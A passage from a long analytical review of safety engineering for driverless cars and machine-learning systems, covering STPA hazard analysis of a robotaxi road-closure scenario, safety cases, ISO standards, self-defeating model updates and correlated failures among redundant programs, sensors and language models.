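| Taxi company | Sets rules and targets for operators, and deadlines for the map supplier | Incidents, waiting times and errors in the map |
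| Remote operator | Approves or rejects a path that the car proposes | What the cameras show, which streets are closed and how old that information is |
| Driving system | Steers, brakes and asks the operator for help | Sensor data, the map and the operator's answer |
| Map supplier | Provides a list of closed streets | Notices from the city and reports from cars |

The map supplier has no authority over the car, so its list counts as information, not a command. According to Leveson and Thomas, confusing the two usually makes little difference, because a later step examines missing and late information anyway. Simply drawing the structure can reveal gaps. In this example, the operator's screen doesn't show when the supplier last updated the map, and the cars have no way to report cones to the supplier.

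The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. The table applies the four types to the operator's approval of a path.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The operator does not approve a clear path while the car is blocking an ambulance | Blocking emergency services |
| The controller gives the command | The operator approves a path into the closed stretch | Entering a closed road |
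| The timing or order is wrong | The operator approves a path after the crew has moved a barrier across it | Entering a closed road |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The approval still applies when the car reaches a second set of cones | Entering a closed road |

Each entry leads to a requirement. The last one, for example, suggests that an approval should expire after a short distance. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list unsafe actions even if a safeguard should catch them, because the safeguard may not suit the situation. The lidar monitor in Perception Simplex would be one such safeguard here, since its guarantee covers only obstacles that stand tall enough above the road, which excludes a trench.

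Finally, the analysts work out why an unsafe action might occur. They might write the following scenario for the approval of a path into the closed stretch:

1. The city closes the street at 10 pm and notifies the map supplier, whose contract allows 12 hours for an update.
2. At 11 pm, the crew leaves a gap of 3.5 metres between the cones for its lorries.
3. The car detects every cone. Its map shows the street as open and the gap is wide enough, but the situation is unusual, so it asks for help.
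4. The operator sees cones on a street that the map shows as open, takes them for a narrowed lane, and approves the path within the company's 15-second target.
5. The car drives through the gap towards the trench.

The supplier, the detector, the planner and the operator have all met their requirements, and a better cone detector would not change the outcome. The company could instead show operators how old the map is, treat a street as closed whenever the cones conflict with the map, and drop the time target for such calls.

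Analysts also have to consider good commands that the system carries out badly. For example, the operator might reject a path but lose the connection to a car that proceeds when it receives no reply. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) found a related problem in a fully automated vehicle. Poor communication could result in wrong signals from the back end (the remote computers that support the vehicle) and leave the vehicle without a valid path at high speed on a highway. This was one possible cause of one of the 27 unsafe control actions in the analysis.

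### Safety cases and reasons to doubt a monitor

STPA produces requirements, but the company still has to show that its cars meet them. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, is built around safety cases and covers the quality of the argument. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, explained in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* when the standard appeared in 2020. It does not prescribe the technology or a driving test.

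UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the latest edition of UL 4600, which added driverless lorries. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and says design teams are expected to add topics of their own. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes how to combine UL 4600 with ISO 5083, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization.

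Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) published templates for such arguments, with funding from Dstl, the British defence laboratory. An author starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For the robotaxi, the claim that cars stay out of closed streets might depend on three others: the map is never more than an hour old, the car detects cones, and operators reject paths into closures. The evidence could be map delivery records, road tests and operator drills.

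The most useful part of the templates is their treatment of defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, such as a record of a car driving into a closure. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim. For instance, the operators may have done well in drills only because they knew they were drills. The author has to answer each defeater with more evidence, a design change or a weaker claim.

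Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters for monitors, which they collected in workshops with other experts. These include false alarms, slow responses and faults that a monitor shares with the sensor it checks. Different kinds of input data and a separate computer would reduce the risk of shared faults. A monitor can also become outdated as sensors and surroundings change.

They also mention the people who take over when a monitor fails, but leave them outside the template's scope. For the robotaxi this would be a serious omission, because the remote operator is one of the safeguards. An author who filled in the template without an analysis like STPA could write a thorough argument about the monitor and never discover that the operator was using an old map.

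### Two ISO standards

Older car safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification is incomplete or the technology does not perform well enough. For example, a camera may work normally but be unable to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard includes an example of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies STPA to a level 4 vehicle, using a much more detailed control structure than the standard's example. It identifies remote operation as an important source of hazards, but does not examine operators' errors in detail.

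A second edition of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. ISO began studying a working draft in July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains in force. The draft's scope includes remote operators and any back-office communication that can affect the car's decisions, so it would cover both the operator and a map update in the road-closure example.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from poor outputs, design errors or hardware errors in AI components, including their interactions with AI outside the car. The draft's abstract also lists data quality, architecture, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, not a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

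### Dobbe's application to AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has argued that AI developers should learn from this tradition. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) begins with Leveson's principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Dobbe discusses a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's first statement emphasised that drivers must stay attentive. US investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry, and that it allowed drivers to disengage for long periods. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should have either made the system able to detect such lorries or restricted it to situations where missing one could not create a hazard. He also warns against simply blaming operators, and notes that after Uber's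 fatal test crash in Tempe, Arizona, investigators criticised the company's safety culture as well as the distracted test driver.

Leveson also argues that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. For example, after a year with few incidents, a robotaxi company might double the number of cars per operator without changing any software. Dobbe recommends audits, investigations and reporting systems to detect such changes, and a culture in which employees can report problems without fear of punishment.

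*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the same ideas to general-purpose AI. It criticises the International AI Safety Report for defining a system as models plus parts such as interfaces and filters, leaving out the people who use it. It gives weather predictions in aviation as an example of safety without high reliability. They can be wrong without causing an accident, because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. This is less reassuring for a driverless taxi, which may have only a second to respond and nobody on board to correct it.

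Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler models will often be the better choice where lives are at stake. His argument doesn't fully support this. If safety is a property of the whole system, engineers could in principle put a general-purpose model behind strict limits, as in the Simplex architecture. In his 2022 chapter, he was more cautious about the methods he favours and called it naive to expect them to apply straightforwardly to AI.

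### Objections to the method

STPA is a worst-case method, so it doesn't estimate the probability of failure. It can show that an operator might approve a dangerous path, but not how often this would happen. A company can rank scenarios by how bad the losses would be, but it can't use STPA to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people do not fail at random in the way this arithmetic assumes, and that calculated probabilities can be badly wrong. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent, or release hot gas, once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. If the aircraft flew 10,000 hours in that time, the estimate implies about a one-in-two-million chance that two cells would vent.

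This is a good argument against trusting such estimates, but not against measuring error rates. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that errors in trained models are easy to find and a perfect model is unlikely, so engineers need statistical limits on the errors. They calculate a model's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a car meets a road closure on one trip in 1,000 and misreads 1% of closures, so that it misreads a closure on one trip in 100,000. If new roadworks double the number of closures it meets, its failure rate from closures also doubles, although the model is the same.

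Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for such systems. They propose analysing the whole system, then the trained models in detail, and working out how the statistical limits combine. STPA could help with the whole-system analysis by identifying which errors matter.

Another objection is that the results depend on the analysts' imagination. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this doesn't apply to the situations and causes that analysts have to fill in, such as a crew that leaves a gap for its lorries. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) presents a newer procedure for building scenarios, which followed eight years of trials and may make omissions less likely. Trained models add another difficulty. In STPA, analysts look for flaws in the way a controller chooses its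 commands, but nobody can tell how a neural network chooses them by reading its weights.

The comparative evidence favours STPA, though most of it comes from the method's developers. Leveson (2003) reported that STPA was more complete than a fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures. Leveson and Thomas later wrote in their handbook that in all the comparisons they knew of, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Some of these comparisons involved a real accident that the analysts had not heard about, and only STPA identified its cause. This is the most persuasive result because it tests the method against a real event. But the handbook gives no figures for any of these comparisons, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

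Finally, the analysis can turn into paperwork. A company can list hundreds of scenarios, write a safety case that satisfies UL 4600 and carry on as before. The Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including some with backups. According to Dulac and colleagues, NASA had over 3,000 waivers at any time, allowing flights to go ahead with potential problems not fully resolved. Foam breaking off the external tank during launch led to the loss of Columbia in 2003, and engineers had known about the problem for two decades. NASA had identified the hazard but was also under pressure to keep to its launch schedule.

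## Can one model be changed without upsetting the others?

Removing a known hazard from a system of trained models often means replacing one model with a better version. Sculley and colleagues warned that such a fix can harm the models downstream, and other researchers have tested this by improving one model in a working system and measuring the effect on the rest.

### Simulated repairs to an image captioner

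In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied the captioning system whose caption put a blender on top of a cake. Building a better version of any of its three models would have taken a lot of engineering, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to correct one model's output by hand. They then ran the later models on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions.

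The workers removed objects and activities that were not in the image from the detector's output and added missing ones. For the language model, they marked sentences that made no sense or read badly for the researchers to remove. For the ranking model, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The full procedure cost $1,850 for 1,000 images.

| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
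|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking model | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Most repairs helped. The full repairs to the three models raised the share by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points when made separately and by 29.1 when made together, so on average the benefits added up much as they would in ordinary software. The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to matter most.

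Some correct repairs also made captions worse. For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had also wrongly listed a computer. After the workers corrected the list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. Correcting activities led to captions such as "A woman holding an office". The overall drop after activity repairs was only seven captions in 1,000, which could be chance.

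Nushi and colleagues do not report how many individual captions each repair harmed. They also did not retrain the later models on the corrected output, so their results do not show whether retraining would have solved the problem.

### When retraining does not help

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as one where a team replaces an upstream model with a version that scores better on its own test and retrains every downstream model to suit it, but at least one downstream model gets worse, even though none of the tests has changed.

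To explain how this can happen, they split the gap between a downstream model and the best possible one into three parts:

downstream error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

- Upstream error is the loss that even an ideal downstream model would suffer, because the upstream output lacks information it needs.
- Approximation error is the extra loss that arises because the team's chosen type of model cannot represent the ideal rule.
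- Estimation error is the extra loss that arises because limited data and imperfect training do not produce the best model of that type.

Suppose the best possible pedestrian detector would miss 2% of pedestrians. The best possible detector that relies on a particular depth model would miss 5%, the best detector of the team's chosen type would miss 6%, and the detector the team actually trained misses 9%. The three errors are 3, 1 and 3 percentage points. A better depth model might reduce the upstream error to 2 points. But if its output is harder to learn from and the estimation error rises to 5 points, the retrained detector will miss 10%.

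Any of the three errors can rise. An image model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which increases the upstream error of a model that identifies breeds. In another example from Wu and colleagues, the better upstream output requires a curved boundary between two classes, but the downstream model can only draw straight lines. In a third, the downstream model could draw the right curve but has only six training examples to learn it from.

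The errors of two upstream models can also cancel. Suppose a car overtaking a lorry needs the position of the lorry's front end. One model estimates the distance to the lorry's rear end, another estimates the lorry's length, and a downstream model combines the two. The rear end is 10 metres ahead and the lorry is 16 metres long, so its front end is 26 metres ahead. In heavy rain, both upstream models place the rear end 2 metres too far forward, giving a distance of 12 metres and a length of 14, which still add up to 26. If engineers correct only the distance, the total falls to 24 metres, and the car may pull in too early.

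Retraining the downstream model would fix this if the error were always 2 metres, because the model could learn to add the 2 metres back. But if the error varies from image to image, the model cannot infer its size.

Improving one model can also make the system worse if it causes models to miss the same cases. Suppose one detector misses 10% of pedestrians, another misses a different 5%, and neither raises false alarms. A downstream model that accepts a report from either will miss nobody. If the team replaces the weaker detector with a copy of the stronger one, the error rate of the replaced component halves, but the system now misses 5% of pedestrians.

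### Better depth estimates and worse detection

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a two-camera detection system that a self-driving car might use. A trained model estimates disparity, or how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Ordinary code converts the disparities into a cloud of points resembling a lidar scan, and separate detectors use the points and images to find cars and pedestrians.

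The conversion is

depth = C / disparity,

where C depends on the cameras. If C is 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel moves the nearer car by about 0.3 metres and the distant one by about 7.

The researchers trained the old disparity model to minimise errors in depth, so distant points mattered most. They trained the new one to minimise errors in disparity, which gives a one-pixel error the same weight at any distance. They judged both by disparity error, which was 1.28 for the old model and 1.21 for the new one. They retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN (P-RCNN) and Frustum PointNet, for each disparity model and tested them on KITTI, a standard collection of recorded street scenes. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with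 fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100.

| Detector and task | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| P-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| P-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| P-RCNN, pedestrians, with distant ones left out of training | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians, with distant ones left out of training | 44.10 | 46.14 |

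Car detection probably suffered because most of the cars were fairly far away. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres, where its error was about 1.2 compared with the old model's 1.32, but less accurate beyond that.

The pedestrian result is stranger, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. However, the detectors' training data also included distant pedestrians, whose points were now noisier. This seems to have made it harder for P-RCNN to learn the shape of a pedestrian. When the researchers left pedestrians beyond 20 metres out of the training data, the better disparity model helped both detectors, though P-RCNN only returned to about its original score (34.20, compared with 34.42).

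This is good evidence that improving a component may not improve the system, even when the interface is clean. The format of the disparity map never changed, so a team could have installed the new model without rewriting any code. An interface contract with separate error limits for near and distant points could have prevented these losses, because the new model would have failed it. A contract would be much less useful against cancelling errors, because the new model could be better on every image and still make the system worse.

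The experiment does not show how often such failures occur, because Wu and colleagues chose an update whose improvements did not match what the detectors needed. They also give a single score for each combination, with no range over repeated training runs, so the drop of about one point for cars could be chance. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is less likely to be. A large enough improvement did help, as P-RCNN's score for cars rose to 68.06 with perfect disparities.

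It also doesn't show that joint training would be better. Passing the detectors' errors back to the disparity model might solve some of these problems, but Wu and colleagues point out that downstream tasks can have conflicting objectives. Here, the car detector needed accuracy at long range, while the pedestrian detector's test score depended on accuracy nearby. Joint training may also be impractical if an outside supplier owns one of the models, or if a model has thousands of downstream users.

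### Later tests with driving systems

More recent experiments have measured how the whole car drives. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined several models that predict other road users' movements with two planners. They ran each combination through 50 simulated traffic scenes and scored its driving from 0 to 1. One planner uses only the most likely prediction, while the other prepares for several possible futures.

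| Predictor | Average prediction error | Score with single-prediction planner | Score with several-futures planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini, a smaller MTR | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple physics, no training | More than 2 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Replacing MTR with the more accurate Wayformer would lower the score with one planner and raise it with the other. Autobot was as accurate as MTR but did much worse with the single-prediction planner, probably because its predictions changed more from one moment to the next, which the accuracy measure doesn't capture. With only 50 scenes and hand-designed planners that could not be retrained, this is not a strict test of self-defeating improvements.

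Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, had more encouraging results at Toyota. They improved three object detectors and passed each one's output to two planners. The share of simulated events that the car handled successfully rose in five of the six combinations, in one case from 71.4% to 79.9%. In the sixth it fell from 59.4% to 58.9%. The improvements in detection were mostly large, so the results fit the evidence that large upstream gains usually carry over.

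However, one of the planners succeeded in 60.7% of events with an improved detector but only 56.8% with a perfect list of the objects in view. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the planner itself was limiting performance. The planner may also have worked better when the detector missed some objects than when it received a complete list, but they did not test this or report retraining either planner.

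In systems trained end to end, a large improvement in one component can also produce only a small improvement in the whole system. In *DriveMamba* (2026), a larger image network made perception much better but closed-loop driving only slightly better. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the perception stage's output before it reached the planner made driving substantially more robust. A narrow interface between components can therefore help even when they are trained together.

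### Ways to limit the damage

Wu and colleagues suggest restricting how a model's output can vary, for example by calibrating its probabilities or rescaling its internal features to a standard range. This protects fixed thresholds, but it would not have helped the car detector, because the new disparity model was less accurate than the old one at the distances that mattered.

Engineers can also adapt the inputs to an existing model. Zhu and colleagues installed a published detector on a vehicle with five cameras, where it scored 0.041 out of 1 at detecting vehicles, even with the correct camera calibration. The detector depended on the camera height and frame rate of the car that had supplied its training data. They raised the score to 0.420 without retraining by adjusting the images and correcting for height and timing. This works when engineers can identify and measure how the new setup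 differs from the original.

Retraining the downstream models deals with consistent changes. But it takes time and data, and each retrained model changes the input to any model that uses its output. In the pedestrian experiment, retraining worked only after the researchers had identified the likely cause and changed the training data.

Backward-compatible training tries to prevent negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a traffic-light model is right on 9,000 of 10,000 images. One update corrects 500 errors and breaks 300 correct answers, while another corrects 200 errors and breaks none. Both raise accuracy to 92%, but the second is much less likely to disrupt downstream models. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) makes the same point about updates with an equal net effect.

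Even very successful updates commonly cause negative flips, in which something that used to work now fails. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword search system with each of three trained ones. Every replacement found relevant text for more questions overall but failed on some that keyword search had handled. One raised the number of successful questions from 1,600 to 2,959 out of 3,452, but 63 that had worked now failed.

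Many of these losses did not affect the final answer. In a small test on another set of questions, Irankhah and Arif gave the search results to a language model. For one replacement, only 24 of 143 negative flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, mainly because the language model was already getting most of those questions wrong.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains that developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining several models, or setting a limit on the flip rate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) instead protects the model's margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, because a correct answer with a small lead is easily lost.

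Preserving compatibility can reduce the benefit of an update. In one collection, Irankhah and Arif merged the old and new search results, which cut losses from 97 to 23 but also cut the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. In another, alternating results from the old and new systems reduced losses and increased the net gain. Teams also cannot easily predict which cases an update will break. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that worked for every update.

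A more basic weakness is that backward-compatible training protects only correct answers, but the teddy-bear caption depended on a wrong one. If a new detector kept every correct answer and only stopped reporting the computer, it would have no negative flips, yet the caption would still get worse.

Teams that update one model need to test the complete system, release the update to a few vehicles first and be able to restore the old version. A limited release finds frequent faults much more easily than rare ones. Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious incidents from one in 100,000 hours to one in 50,000. At the higher rate, a trial with 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day would see one incident about every 50 days, far too few to reveal the change quickly. Waymo has had to issue recalls to fix software its fleet was already using.

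Restoring the old version can fail too. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) warns that an update may break the procedures for rollback, fallback or safe interruption. If a team has retrained the planner for a new detector, for example, restoring only the old detector creates a combination that nobody has tested. The team needs to save and restore matching versions together.

The table compares these remedies on three of the problems described above.

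| Remedy | A threshold stops suiting a model's probabilities | Disparity errors grow at long range | Two models' errors no longer cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated outputs | Largely prevents it | Little help | Little help |
| Retraining downstream models | Helps if the team also resets the threshold | May need different training data | Cannot recover missing information |
| Backward-compatible training | May reduce it | Helps if it protects accuracy at long range | Little help, because the old errors were useful |
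| Trial release and rollback | Likely to reveal it | Reveals it if the trial measures distant objects | Reveals it only if such cases occur often enough |

### Approving updates in advance

Regulators face a similar problem, since reviewing every update from scratch would discourage makers from improving their models. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application for each, although other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for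 Medical Devices*, 2025). An international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

A similar plan for a car might let a company retrain its disparity model on new images if the error does not rise at any distance, the retrained detectors score at least as well as before, and the whole car still passes a fixed set of simulated scenarios. The choice of tests would matter a great deal, because the model that made P-RCNN worse at finding pedestrians would have passed a plan that required only a lower average disparity error.

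### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments compares the same updates in separately and jointly trained versions of one driving system. A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Researchers build two versions of a system with the same modules and data. They train the modules separately in one version and together in the other.
2. An outside group chooses 20 perception upgrades in advance, such as more training data or a larger image network, so that nobody can select those most likely to succeed or fail.
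3. In the separate version, the researchers install each upgrade first without retraining the downstream models and then with retraining. In the joint version, they retrain the whole system each time.
4. As a control, they retrain both versions several times without any upgrade, changing only the random starting values, because this alone may break some scenarios.
5. They run every version through the same closed-loop scenarios and record new failures, new successes, the severity of any collisions and the cost of retraining.

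If upgrades to the separate version caused few additional failures compared with the control, even without downstream retraining, this would strongly support loose coupling. If they caused many failures that retraining fixed, teams could still develop components separately but would have to update and test them together. If the joint version had fewer new failures than the separate one even after downstream retraining, there would be much less reason to use separation to make updates safer.

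The test would have to be large. If one design failed 1% of the scenarios it had previously passed and the other failed 2%, the researchers would need to test each design on about 2,300 such scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The *ContinualDrive* experiments used 56 scenarios.

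## Do separate safeguards fail independently?

An update that makes one model worse does less harm if another part of the car catches its mistakes. How much protection a second safeguard adds depends on how often it fails on the same occasions as the first. For safeguards A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose a system fails only when safeguards A and B both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, B fails in one in 1,000 of the cases that defeat A, so both fail together once in a million cases. If B instead fails in a tenth of the cases that defeat A, they fail together once in 10,000. B is still worth having, because the system fails only a tenth as often as it would with A alone. But assuming independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of 100.

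The more safeguards a system has, the larger the error that can come from assuming they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the arithmetic for safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If ten of them were independent, they would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If a single cause disabled all ten in one case in 1,000, that estimate would be too low by a factor of ten million. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason, such as a power cut, a wrong map or a gap in the data used to train two models.

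### Some cases are hard for everyone

Safeguards can also fail together when they share no parts at all. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained why for ordinary programs. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Eckhardt and Lee gave each input a difficulty θ, which is the proportion of all the programs that such teams might write that would fail on it. The probability that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ over all inputs. The probability that two both fail is the average of θ², and

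average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The programs would fail independently only if the variance were zero, which requires every input to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. So even teams that never communicate will usually produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and each of two detectors misses a pedestrian in 10% of the hard scenes and never in the others. Each fails once in 1,000 scenes overall. But when the first fails, the scene must be hard, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too. They fail together once in 10,000 scenes, although nothing connects them except the difficulty of the scene.

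Nobody had measured how difficulty is distributed across inputs, so Eckhardt and Lee invented distributions. In one they considered reasonable, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicted a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs instead of the five predicted by the formula. If more than half of all programs would fail on some input, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail on that input.

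The formula describes an average over randomly chosen pairs of programs. A particular pair can fail together less often than independent programs would if the inputs that defeat one are easy for the other, so engineers have a reason to choose deliberately different safeguards.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the best-known experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program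 that had already gone through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. However, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching does not explain them.

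Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. But many programs failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated in the code, as one would expect if those inputs were simply difficult.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programmers had followed no rigorous method, the testing had been inadequate and the task was too small. They also cited a later UCLA experiment that had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs. They added that a NASA-led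 study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had used methods close to UCLA's and had also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on the main question of whether the programs failed independently, though all these experiments used students and small programs.

One critic raised a stronger objection, that a vote gives a wrong result only when a majority of programs make the same mistake, because otherwise their disagreement reveals that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, which works well for trains, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally safe response.

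Redundancy still helped a great deal, cutting failures from an average of 700 inputs per million for a single program to 40 per million for three programs voting together. But given the individual programs' failure rates, the voting group would have failed on only about 1 input per million if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this task, and that nobody should rely on it without further evidence where lives are at stake.

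### Shared mistakes in trained models

Trained models often learn from similar data, so they might make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

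These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low standard of comparison. If the answer key has a mistake, two good models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. It shows how often, when both fail, comparing their answers would not expose the error, which is what matters when one model monitors another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

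Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming, because they make extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent experiments. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's task with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and found substantial common failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. In both experiments, more varied programs did better, but their failures were still far from independent.

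### Cameras, lidar and radar

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that neural networks using data from the same sensor make correlated errors, and that redundancy makes a system easier to test only if the correlation is extremely low. A car can use sensors that work on different physical principles, which should help most when the separate models would otherwise process the same images.

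Different sensors catch some of each other's mistakes. In *VaLID* (2024), camera models detected objects that a lidar model had missed in KITTI's street scenes, although the lidar models were more accurate overall. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that, for pedestrians in nuScenes, distance affected camera detectors more than lidar detectors, but both did worse when the pedestrian was partly hidden.

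Using two kinds of sensor helps most where their weaknesses differ. For example, low sun affects the camera, while heavy spray affects the lidar. But pedestrians partly hidden by parked vans are hard for both to detect, so the two sensors are likely to miss the same pedestrians more often than their overall error rates would suggest if they failed independently.

Some faults affect how a car combines data from its sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (November 2026) contrasts a camera blinded by the sun, which radar can compensate for, with a calibration fault that makes different sensors place the same object in different positions. With the calibration fault, each sensor appears healthy, and changing how much weight each one gets does not remove the offset. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using sensors that work on different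 principles can often reduce shared causes of poor performance but not eliminate them. A monitor that is not trained on data, like the one in Perception Simplex, cannot share a gap in training data with the models it checks, but it may depend on the same lidar.

### The crash in Tempe

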